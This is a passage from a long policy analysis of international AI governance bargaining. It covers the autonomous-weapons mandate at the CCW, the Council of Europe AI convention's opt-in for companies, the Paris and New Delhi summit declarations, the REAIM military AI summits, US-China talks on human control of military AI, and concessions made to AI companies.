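Nakamitsu seems to have compared the mandate with having none, while the critics seem to have compared it with the treaty negotiations that most states wanted. But supporters of a treaty had another option. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had pointed out before the conference that Article 8 of the convention lets any state propose a protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Seventy parties had already said they favoured negotiations.

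However, Article 8 also provides that governments adopt a new protocol in the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could have argued that they still had a veto over the final text. To escape the veto entirely, states would have had to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did, probably without Russia, the United States or Israel. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate as much as Austria did, but largely for this reason it warned the preparatory meeting against moving the talks elsewhere.

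### Why chairs like adopted texts

Everyone can see whether a conference adopted a text, but it takes much longer to see whether the text is good. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the expert group's agreement in September before the text was public. A mediator may have principles of her own, as the UN envoy at Lomé did, but a failed conference will hurt her reputation much sooner than a weak paragraph in the text.

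Hosts have even more at stake. In den Bosch asked the expert group to show the outside world that delegations in Geneva could still reach consensus. After the November conference, Thöni said he was particularly pleased "as president of this conference and as representative of Switzerland". He also said the deal proved that dialogue was still possible in Geneva. India probably had a similar motive for seeking as many signatures as possible at the 2026 AI summit in Delhi.

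Both men faced a consensus rule and determined opponents, so they may have given away no more than they had to. But Switzerland was a friendly mediator that also stood to gain from any deal at all. If Thöni told the seven that "elaborate" was the most they could get, they had some reason to doubt it, even though his government shared their aim.

The best defence of a chair who accepts a weak text is that doing so keeps the process going. The expert group's mandate was running out, and without a new one the group would have ended. Weak mandates have also led to progress before. The vague 2021 mandate was followed by the rolling text and then by an agreed definition, which the US delegation said had long eluded the group. Support for a treaty grew too. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries calling for new law in 2021, and Stop Killer Robots counted 130 in August 2026, though the two counts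 may not be strictly comparable.

Still, the opponents, who hold the veto, hardly changed in those five years, and armies kept developing the weapons during the talks. Human Rights Watch was already saying in 2021 that countries needed a different route, so supporters of the process have now lost at least five years by defending it in the same way. Panama's response seems the most practical. It told the preparatory meeting that if governments only wanted to repeat the old discussions, they should limit the group to five days of meetings. A chair who accepts a weak mandate could at least insist on a short one, and the two years agreed in November are better in this respect than the American five.

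### The plastics draft that lost the ambitious states

In August 2025, Luis Vayas Valdivieso, the Ecuadorian diplomat chairing the UN talks on plastic pollution, tried a similar concession, and the governments that wanted a strong treaty refused it. The session, which was meant to be the last, was also held in Geneva and run by consensus. More than 100 countries wanted limits on plastic production, while Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil producers wanted a treaty about waste.

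On 13 August, a day before the session was due to end, Vayas issued a draft with no limits on production and no controls on hazardous chemicals in plastics. Panama, Colombia, the European Union and many others rejected it. The Gulf states were also dissatisfied, because they wanted an even narrower treaty. On the last night Vayas produced a revised draft, again without production limits. The session ended on 15 August with no agreement, and in October he announced that he would step down.

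Supporters of a strong treaty probably had two reasons to reject the plastics draft but accept the weapons mandate. The plastics draft was the proposed treaty itself, so accepting it would have written its weak terms into law, whereas the weapons mandate left the question of binding rules open. Refusing would also do less harm in the plastics talks, which could continue after a failed session, while the weapons group would have had no mandate.

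Vayas's experience should warn the chair of the Article 7 talks that the forty have a participation constraint too. In the earlier example, weakening the rule from 0.8 to 0.5 raised the treaty's score from 40 to 50, but only because the holdout joined and nobody left. If members with a fifth of the world's AI capability left over the weaker rule, the score would fall to 0.5 × 80 = 40, the same as before the concession. So before showing anyone a weaker draft, the chair should ask the forty in private which of them would refuse to sign it.

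## How the first AI treaty left most companies out

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest real case to the chair's choice over Article 7. The Council's parliamentary assembly had called since 2020 for a binding treaty covering companies as well as governments, and the European Commission wanted this too. The United States said it could sign only if the treaty excluded companies by default and let each state choose whether to include them. The negotiators agreed, and the United States signed in September 2024. It has not ratified the treaty, which has yet to enter into force.

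*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), by Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, gives a detailed account of the bargaining. It draws on seven anonymous interviews from the summer of 2025. The interviewees included a government negotiator, two members of the drafting committee's steering group, and representatives of the Commission, civil society and business. Officials have some reason to remember their own concessions as unavoidable, so their accounts of motives are less certain than the contents of the drafts.

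### An observer with a strong hand

Only the Council of Europe's 46 members had votes in the committee that drafted the treaty. The United States, Canada and Japan were observers, so the members could in principle have adopted a text that the United States disliked. But Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for all 27 EU states, dominated the talks.

The Biden administration and the European Commission both wanted a treaty. The administration hoped democracies would agree on how governments should and should not use AI, and it saw such an agreement as useful in its rivalry with China. The Commission wanted to spread the EU's approach to regulation beyond Europe. It delayed the talks until EU governments had given it a mandate, so serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

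Many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, thought wide membership mattered more than an ambitious treaty that few countries would join. The American negotiators probably knew this, which would have made it easier for them to keep resisting rules for companies.

Governments also drafted the treaty in private. The United States, Britain and some EU members wanted confidentiality, partly because negotiating positions had leaked, and the Commission gave way. Civil society groups could speak in the plenary sessions but not join the drafting group. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, followed the talks for the parliamentary assembly under similar limits. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024), she complained that the drafting group settled the treaty's scope at the very end, which left the plenary no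 time for a meaningful debate.

### Two defaults

Suppose a welfare office uses AI to decide who gets benefits, and a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Everyone agreed the treaty should cover the welfare office. The Commission wanted it to cover the bank too, unless the bank's government opted out by exempting companies. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and Britain, wanted it to cover the bank only if the bank's government opted in.

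The Commission argued that AI could threaten people's rights whoever used it, so a treaty that excluded companies would achieve much less. It also wanted to signal that companies have responsibilities, even if each state could decide how to enforce them. The opt-out model fitted the EU's AI Act, which regulates both public bodies and companies.

The American negotiators had limited legal authority. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, so the Biden administration could use only the powers it already had. Its 2023 executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. Congress had already let the government set terms for its contractors, so the negotiators could accept duties for companies working on behalf of public bodies. Accepting duties for other companies would have meant promising to regulate them before Congress had decided whether to do so. Other governments could check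 most of these limits by reading American law, which made them more believable than many claims about domestic limits.

Biden's limited legal authority does not fully explain the American position. Under the opt-out model, the United States could have declared an exemption and joined without regulating its companies. Hoxtell notes that the final text spared it the political inconvenience of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. So at least part of the Commission's concession protected the Americans from embarrassment and had little to do with what Biden could legally promise.

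### What Article 3 requires

Article 3 of the treaty settled the dispute (Council of Europe, 2024). Each member must apply the whole treaty to AI activities by public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf". For all other companies, the member "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's "object and purpose".

Each state must declare how it will do this when it signs or ratifies the treaty. It can either apply the treaty's main chapters to companies or promise "other appropriate measures". The main chapters cover matters such as transparency, discrimination, risk assessment and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. A state may change its declaration at any time.

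The word "shall" binds every member to do something about companies, so the result is a little stronger than a pure opt-in. But the duty is very easy to meet. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), a state does not necessarily need new legislation and may use voluntary measures. A government could perhaps comply by encouraging its companies to follow a code of conduct.

Stricter wording had been available only a few months earlier. A December draft from the Council of Europe (2023) set out three options.

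| Version | What it required for companies |
|---|---|
| Option A | The convention applies to them as it does to public authorities |
| Option B | States take "appropriate steps" to realise the convention |
| Option C | The convention applies, but states address company risks "progressively" |
| Final text | Each state chooses between the main chapters and "other appropriate measures" |

The final text is closest to Option B, with the declaration added. By the test for Article 7, choosing this text over Option A traded a principle, because a state can now rely on voluntary measures for its companies. Under Option A, it would have had to apply the convention to them.

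Civil society groups also wanted clear obligations during the early stages of research, but most governments feared that these would hold back innovation. Article 3 therefore leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would mostly not cover a frontier model still inside a company's laboratory, even in a state that had chosen to include companies. Article 7 could therefore draw very little from the treaty on such models.

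### National security, with the sides reversed

On national security, the United States wanted the treaty to cover more than the EU side did. American officials argued that governments that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds. They also wanted a strict clause partly because they expected it to keep out countries such as China, which would not accept limits on its security agencies. This use of strict terms to narrow the membership was the opposite of their approach to companies.

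The argument about China is a little puzzling, because any party to the treaty could keep China out without a clause on national security. A country that did not help draft the treaty can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every existing party consents. Perhaps the Americans doubted that the United States would become a party, or perhaps the argument mattered less at the time than the interviewees later remembered.

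Member governments gave the Commission no authority to include national security in the convention. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and the governments had insisted on excluding it from the AI Act. The United States eventually accepted that the EU would not change its position.

Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security, "with the understanding that" those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. The article excludes national defence altogether.

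Hoxtell counts the reference to human rights law as a success for civil society, but it looks weaker than most of the wording proposed in the December draft. Three of that draft's four options on national security exempted activities only "if" they complied with international law, and only where "essential" security interests were at stake. A security agency that used AI unlawfully would apparently have lost the exemption under those options, whereas under the final wording it probably keeps the exemption and answers only for breaking other laws.

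The exemption has limits. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake. It also covers civilian uses of systems that serve both security and civilian purposes.

Each side refused to go further than its domestic politics allowed, and the treaty ended up with both exemptions. Nothing in Hoxtell's account suggests that the two sides traded one for the other.

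### Why the EU could accept a weak text

The Commission conceded on covering companies without giving up any rule that applied in Europe. The AI Act set obligations for companies that sell or use AI in the EU, and a weak treaty could not loosen them. EU officials also knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty. Hoxtell reports that European negotiators came to see a more flexible text as necessary for a more global agreement.

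The Commission later explained the overlap to EU governments in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (EU Monitor, 2025). It said that the Act already covers most of the treaty's principles and obligations, and in more detail, and that the EU would carry out the treaty exclusively through the Act and other EU law. The treaty therefore requires almost nothing new of the EU.

People outside the EU lost the most from the concession. Option A might have given people in Britain or Japan protection against companies' AI systems, which people in France already had under the Act. The Commission sincerely wanted the treaty to cover companies and resisted the concession for a long time, but it had less to lose than it implied.

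Companies had little reason to bargain for themselves. American firms expected no new rules from the treaty, and European firms would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the talks, but business attendance at the plenaries dropped considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023. This drop is fairly good evidence that the treaty would change little for companies.

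### The chair and his critics

Thomas Schneider, the committee's chair, defended the result in a 2024 essay. In a passage that Hoxtell quotes, he wrote that effective AI governance "had to be binding yet flexible", with room for states to adapt the obligations to their own laws.

In April 2024 the parliamentary assembly's legal affairs committee, for which Ævarsdóttir wrote her report, welcomed the treaty as a whole but regretted that it did not cover public bodies and companies equally. Its draft opinion called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". It also pointed out that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors. On this view, the treaty was weaker than obligations the Council of Europe's members had accepted long before.

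The committee urged those members to declare that the main chapters would apply to companies. It also proposed limiting the national security exemption to cases where it was necessary and deleting the exclusion of national defence. It wanted to add articles on the environment and on whistleblowers, both of which were in the December draft. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 without these changes to Article 3.

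In March 2024 the EU's own privacy watchdog, the European Data Protection Supervisor, expressed concern about the treaty's scope, clarity and lack of clear prohibitions, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The supervisor's representatives had been part of the Commission's delegation.

Civil society groups argued that most of the risks come from how companies design and use AI. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, warned that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal". The groups did win some concessions, including a requirement for states to assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

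In the explanatory report, the treaty's drafters expected states to improve their coverage of companies as their own regulation developed. The assembly's committee hoped that reporting and peer pressure would also help. Neither has had a chance to work. Each state must submit its first report within two years of becoming a party, but the conference that receives the reports will not exist until the treaty enters into force.

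### What the concession has bought so far

The concession attracted signatures from all four governments that had wanted the opt-in model. The United States and Britain signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council of Europe members, and Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States.

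The treaty's flexibility may also have helped attract smaller countries. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, said he particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to national law, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk.

As of early December, only the EU seems to have ratified the treaty, so it is not yet in force. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records that members consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU completed its ratification on 15 May.

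The EU's way of joining has also made the threshold harder to reach. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and the EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three. All 27 EU countries are Council of Europe members, but they are not joining separately. The Council of the European Union, a separate body in which EU governments vote, gives the legal reason in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The treaty overlaps so much with EU law that only the EU itself has the power to join.

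At least three of the four missing ratifications must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027, because it has a three-month waiting period. EU countries might still join later if the EU fails to get 27 votes in the treaty's conference, but the conference won't settle its voting rules until the treaty takes effect.

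Few states have declared what they will do about companies.

| Signatory | Declaration on companies |
|---|---|
| European Union | Will apply the main chapters, through the AI Act |
| Norway | Will apply the main chapters |
| Ukraine | Will take "other appropriate measures" |
| United States, Britain, Canada, Japan | None so far |

The other 14 signatories, including Ævarsdóttir's own country, Iceland, have not made a declaration either. They can wait until they ratify.

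Ukraine's declaration largely repeats the wording of Article 3 and names no measures. The Commission had fought to make declarations mandatory, but a state can evidently comply without revealing its plans. The two stronger declarations, from the EU and Norway, may not change much in practice, because the EU is relying on a law it already had and Norway adopts most EU market rules anyway through the European Economic Area. No government has yet promised full coverage of companies in a place where EU law was unlikely to require something similar.

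The United States has since moved away from even the duties for public bodies that it had accepted in the treaty. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had made it easy for the American negotiators to agree to those duties. Hoxtell considers it "highly unlikely" that the United States will ratify the treaty under Trump. A later president could still try, because the American signature stands.

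In the earlier example of a holdout with half of the world's AI capability, the worst result was a weaker rule with the holdout still outside, and the convention is now in roughly that position. The loss is smaller here because any state can still declare full coverage of companies. But other states can rely on voluntary measures, and every party would have to accept any change to Article 3 after the treaty enters into force.

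A stricter treaty might not have done much better. Britain, Canada and Japan might have stayed away along with the United States, leaving the EU and a group of mostly small neighbours with few frontier developers. The negotiators could have made the concession conditional, for example by having the treaty cover companies by default unless at least two of the four governments that wanted the opt-in model ratified by a set date. Instead, all four got the wording they wanted before any of them had ratified.

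## What AI summits and leaders' talks gave up, and who signed

The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention but never ratified it. Declarations from AI summits need no ratification. A government either endorses the text or stays out, so anyone can see within days which powerful states a softer text has attracted. The American government refused one summit text in February 2025 and endorsed a much softer one a year later. This suggests that concessions on wording work, though several other things also changed between the two summits.

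### From Paris to New Delhi

The summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain. The discussion moved from existential risk there to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

In between came the Paris summit of February 2025, where the hosts asked governments to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories promise an "inclusive approach" that will make AI "human rights based, human-centric, ethical" and safe. EU governments had received the text by 7 February, three days before the summit opened. The covering note, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), mentions only a minor change to the title since the previous version.

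China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. India had co-chaired the summit with France (Business Standard, 2025), so it had seen two major governments reject the statement's language before it hosted the next summit in February 2026.

The New Delhi declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. Governments "take note of" most of what the summit produced, a phrase diplomats use to avoid approving something outright.

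| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | No mention |
| Inclusion | In the title and the text | No mention |
| Safety | AI should be safe | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| United States | Refused | Endorsed |
| Britain | Refused | Endorsed |
| China | Signed | Endorsed |

The Paris statement was not binding either, so by the test for Article 7 the hosts in New Delhi gave up no duty. They did give up agreed language on human rights and inclusion. That loss is small but real, because diplomats often copy wording from earlier declarations and now have a more recent text without that language.

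### What the drafts show

EU governments received a draft of the New Delhi declaration on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. That draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), was already labelled "revised". The final declaration differs from it only in small corrections, such as "work to foster" for "work to fostering". The Council circulated the same text on 13 February for the European Commission to endorse on the EU's behalf. If anyone softened the declaration to win signatures, they did so by 10 February.

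DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, reports that negotiators changed the name of a planned shared library of tools and tests for AI systems from "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons". The primary documents don't confirm the change, because the draft of 10 February already has the new name and the briefing doesn't quote an earlier draft with the old one.

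It is plausible, though. The working group responsible for the commons was called Safe and Trusted AI, but the matching part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The declaration does not contain the word "safety". DGA Group attributes the softer wording to external pressure but does not name a government, so it is also unclear who would have asked for it.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said during the summit that he expected at least 70 signatories, according to Time. His government then delayed the declaration's release from Friday to Saturday to maximise the number of signatories, the Oman Observer reports. The wording had not changed in substance for more than a week, so the hosts evidently used the extra day to collect endorsements rather than redraft.

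### The case for leaving safety in the background

Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the working group, defends its approach in a Carnegie India interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He argues that existential risk was the wrong place to start in countries where AI could improve basic health care and education. He also disputes that the summit neglected safety, estimating that more than 60 percent of its events dealt with access, safety, cooperation across borders and related subjects. That category is so broad that the figure gives little indication of how many events dealt with dangerous AI.

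His group also produced a guidance note that listed the issues a national AI policy should cover but left governments free to decide what to do about each. Twenty-two countries endorsed it, and Ravindran thinks almost none of them would have endorsed a prescriptive one. His view is useful evidence because he worked on the wording with the group's members and knew what they had objected to. However, he was defending his own work, and nobody tested his claim by offering a stricter note.

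Only about a quarter as many countries backed this note as backed the declaration, even though it required little of them. Governments may have been wary of anything that resembled advice on their laws, or the hosts may have put less effort into promoting the note.

Ravindran's argument also depends on how large the danger is. He mocked the idea of opening the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI". If the risk were that small, almost nothing would be lost by giving up references to safety in exchange for a friendlier discussion. Many AI researchers would put it thousands of times higher. On their view, the New Delhi summit gave little attention to the subject the summit series was founded to address.

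DGA Group found that, apart from adopting the Trusted AI Commons, the summit made no concrete progress on the standards and evaluations discussed at earlier summits. The Commons had not yet opened to the public, and Ravindran said in June that it didn't have enough money to develop anything itself.

### Ninety-two endorsements

Governments kept joining after the summit, so any count needs a date. On 21 February, Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, counted 91 signatories on 6 March. By 31 May the foreign ministry listed 92, including 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. The Paris total also grew, from 58 countries in early reports to 61 in Climate Action's *Leaders from Government,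 Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (13 February 2025).

An older list, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 87 countries. The three missing from it are Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Their support may matter to the host's standing, but none of them trains frontier models.

The United States and China matter far more, and because both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, its coverage was nearly as high as possible. But its score on the earlier measure, strictness times coverage, is still close to zero, because a government could endorse the declaration and carry on as before.

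Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). The endorsement alone doesn't show that, since governments also endorse things that protect the public. But Kak's suspicion is reasonable, because the text's main proposals on security include "industry-led voluntary measures".

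### Other reasons to sign

The softer wording probably helped to win over the United States. On the Friday of the summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said "we totally reject global governance of AI". His government had also declined to sign in Paris, warning that regulation could slow innovation. It seems unlikely that it would have endorsed a declaration that called for international rules.

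Besides softer wording, India offered the United States its membership in the American-led Pax Silica group, which it joined at the summit as relations between the two countries were warming (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The two governments also signed a separate declaration that Friday, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". American companies announced investments in India, and American officials announced a $200 million AI package for the Indo-Pacific.

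In New Delhi the terms were weakened and the side benefits grew at the same time, so we can't tell which change made signing worthwhile for the United States. Refusing to sign would also have snubbed a country that the United States was courting.

The agenda also changed, from making AI inclusive and sustainable in Paris to largely spreading its use in New Delhi. Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the Indian summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the event as an opportunity to sell American technology to allies, and the delegation included an under secretary of commerce. The United States had good reason to support the summit because it had the best products to sell.

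Weaker language is an even less likely explanation for Britain's change of mind. In 2025 a government spokesperson said that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer about governance and has little on national security, yet Britain endorsed it. Britain may have wanted to follow the United States or to stay on good terms with India.

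China had signed in Paris, so the hosts did not need a concession to win it over. It endorsed this declaration too, but DGA Group noted that few Chinese participants came. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's products because it thought they duplicated UN work.

The comparison covers two governments that changed their minds, and both had other reasons to do so. Softer wording may have been necessary but not sufficient for the American endorsement. We could tell only if India had offered the Paris wording with the same trade ties and agenda.

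### Three summits on military AI

By contrast, the hosts of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI made the texts more specific each time and lost the most powerful states as signatories.

| Summit | Text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
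| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

None of these texts was binding. The A Coruña text affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35 countries that endorsed it.

Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. This problem resembles free riding in the ten-country model, except that here a country that shows restraint might also lose a war.

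The United States refused the text in Spain about two weeks before it endorsed the one in New Delhi. The same administration was in office and both texts were voluntary, so this is a somewhat better comparison than Paris and New Delhi. It suggests that the US government doesn't refuse all international texts on AI, but also doesn't accept a text just because it is voluntary. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specific wording, because a text about weapons affects American interests very differently from one about spreading AI to new markets.

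The fall from about 60 endorsements to 35 may have other causes. The United States changed presidents between Seoul and A Coruña. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. China had already dropped out in 2024, when the text was milder than in 2026.

The REAIM hosts could argue that a text with 35 committed supporters is more useful than one that everyone signs and ignores. The 35 can compare how they test weapons and train officers, and a later treaty could build on that. But the states that most need to restrain each other did not sign, and the hosts accepted fewer signatures at A Coruña without getting any legally binding commitments in return.

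### A coalition of two

The United States and China have also tried to reach agreements on AI between themselves. Underdal's law suggests that two governments should find this easier than ninety. Their leaders met three times in 2026 and produced something on AI each time, but very little of it is in writing.

In May they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and announced a wider framework for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". China's foreign ministry repeated the phrase in November, when it promised an action plan but gave no details or timeline.

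In September, after three days of meetings in Washington, the US and China said in separate statements, not a joint text, that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on detail. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, but had not yet signed it.

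The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's state news agency was still calling it AI in November.

The incident channel is probably the most useful of these results. If an AI agent built in one country broke into computers in the other, officials could ask whether it was an accident before they responded. Neither side has to limit its own AI to benefit from the channel, so each would gain by joining even if it distrusted the other. But because it requires no such limits, the channel doesn't make either country's models safer.

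### Four versions of human control

On 19 November the two presidents met in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the understanding in more than one way. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, which differs from all of these.

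| Who described it | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | "Any military decisions" that AI makes | Humans should "always be involved" |
| Bessent, in the same sentence | "Major military actions" | AI should not be "autonomous" |
| Bessent, later in the interview | Launching a "major military operation" | A human should be involved |
| Xinhua, on what Xi told Trump | AI in general | The two countries should keep it "under human control" |

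These versions would have very different effects. Suppose a drone picks out and attacks a single vehicle without human approval. That would violate the first version, but probably not the second or third, because an attack on one vehicle is not a major operation. Suppose instead that an officer has a few minutes to read a plan with a thousand targets chosen by AI, and approves it. The third version would allow the attack because a human was involved, though few people would say the officer had control over it.

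Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions, and it reports what Xi proposed to Trump rather than what they agreed. The Chinese readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but the American government had not published its own account of the meeting by 20 November. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

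An earlier agreement between the two countries was narrower but clearer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the statement. The 2026 understanding seems to cover far more kinds of force, but the governments have no agreed sentence that either could quote to the other.

The understanding may not change much either. A US Defense Department directive had already required autonomous weapons to allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force. If both armies would have kept a person involved in major operations anyway, the understanding has no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense. Its value would then be that each side might worry a little less about the other handing a war over to machines, but with no way to check, each would have to rely on trust.

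### What stayed off the table

Advanced chips, the subject that mattered most to AI competition, seem to have had no part in the deal. CNA noted that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned them. The readout also left out rare earths and the trade truce, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The leaders may still have discussed these subjects in private, and Trump said that they had talked about trade.

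*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) describes how Xi called for cooperation on AI before the meeting, while new chip restrictions were already straining relations. An American rule further limiting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. Bessent said after the meeting that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition.

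Leaving chips out probably made an announcement possible. If the Chinese government had insisted on relief from export controls, or the American government had insisted on a promise not to evade them, the talks might have produced nothing on AI. But leaving chips out also removed the main thing either side could have traded for a firmer commitment. For example, China might accept inspections of its military AI in return for better chips, though the American government would be very reluctant to offer them. Sebenius's work on adding and removing issues suggests that a narrow agenda can make a small deal easier to reach but rule out a large one.

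Analysts disagree about whether the small deals were worthwhile. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, told The Standard that the three summits had served China's aim of "dragging things out". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, said after the September meeting that regular contact between officials and militaries could make the relationship more durable. Both could be right, because a channel that officials use would have some value even if the Chinese government agreed to it mainly to gain time. However, neither government has yet reported using the channel.

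The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported on 5 December that Trump said Xi would attend (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The American hosts had cut back the G20's own agenda by July, and sources in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) described the summit as a backdrop for the two leaders' meeting. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, so the presidents will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.

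## Concessions made to keep AI companies in

Trump and Xi can agree that people should control AI, but private companies build and run most of the leading systems. A company can't join a treaty, so governments use laws, contracts and voluntary pledges instead. Companies bargain over all three, and officials often soften the terms to win their support. Such concessions are less clearly necessary for companies than for states, because a government can bind a company without its consent.

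### What a company gains by staying out

A state that refuses a treaty is usually not bound by its rules, but a company that refuses a voluntary code may still face a law on the same subject. Refusing is therefore less attractive to the company, and a small benefit may be enough to make it sign.

Suppose a company earns €2 billion a year in Europe and a testing rule would cost it €300 million. The company will refuse if the rule is only a pledge whose boost to its reputation is worth €50 million, but it will comply if testing is a legal condition of selling in Europe, because it still keeps €1.7 billion. If it can comply either by following an official code for €300 million or by designing its own method for €350 million, it will sign the code. The drafters could add up to €50 million to the code's cost before the company preferred its own method, and the company would leave Europe only if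 both routes cost more than €2 billion.

The company can also threaten to withhold a product. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images and sound in the EU, because it found European regulation unpredictable. The threat is most believable when a rule's costs spread beyond the market where it applies. If testing for Europe delayed a model worldwide and cost €3 billion, the company in the example would do better not to release it in Europe. Moving its headquarters would help much less, since the EU's AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based.

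A company's home government can bargain for it too. American negotiators got the Council of Europe's convention to exclude companies by default, and the US administration also criticised the EU's code of practice, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). EU officials who would refuse Meta a concession might grant it to a government that could raise tariffs. But a home government can also act against a company. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

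A company that shows restraint alone is in a worse position than a country in the ten-country model, because it may also lose customers to its rivals. Anthropic loosened its central safety pledge in early 2026 as competition grew. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, takes the harsher view that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

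The same pressure can make a company prefer a strict law to a mild pledge, because the €300 million is much easier to bear if every rival has to spend it too.

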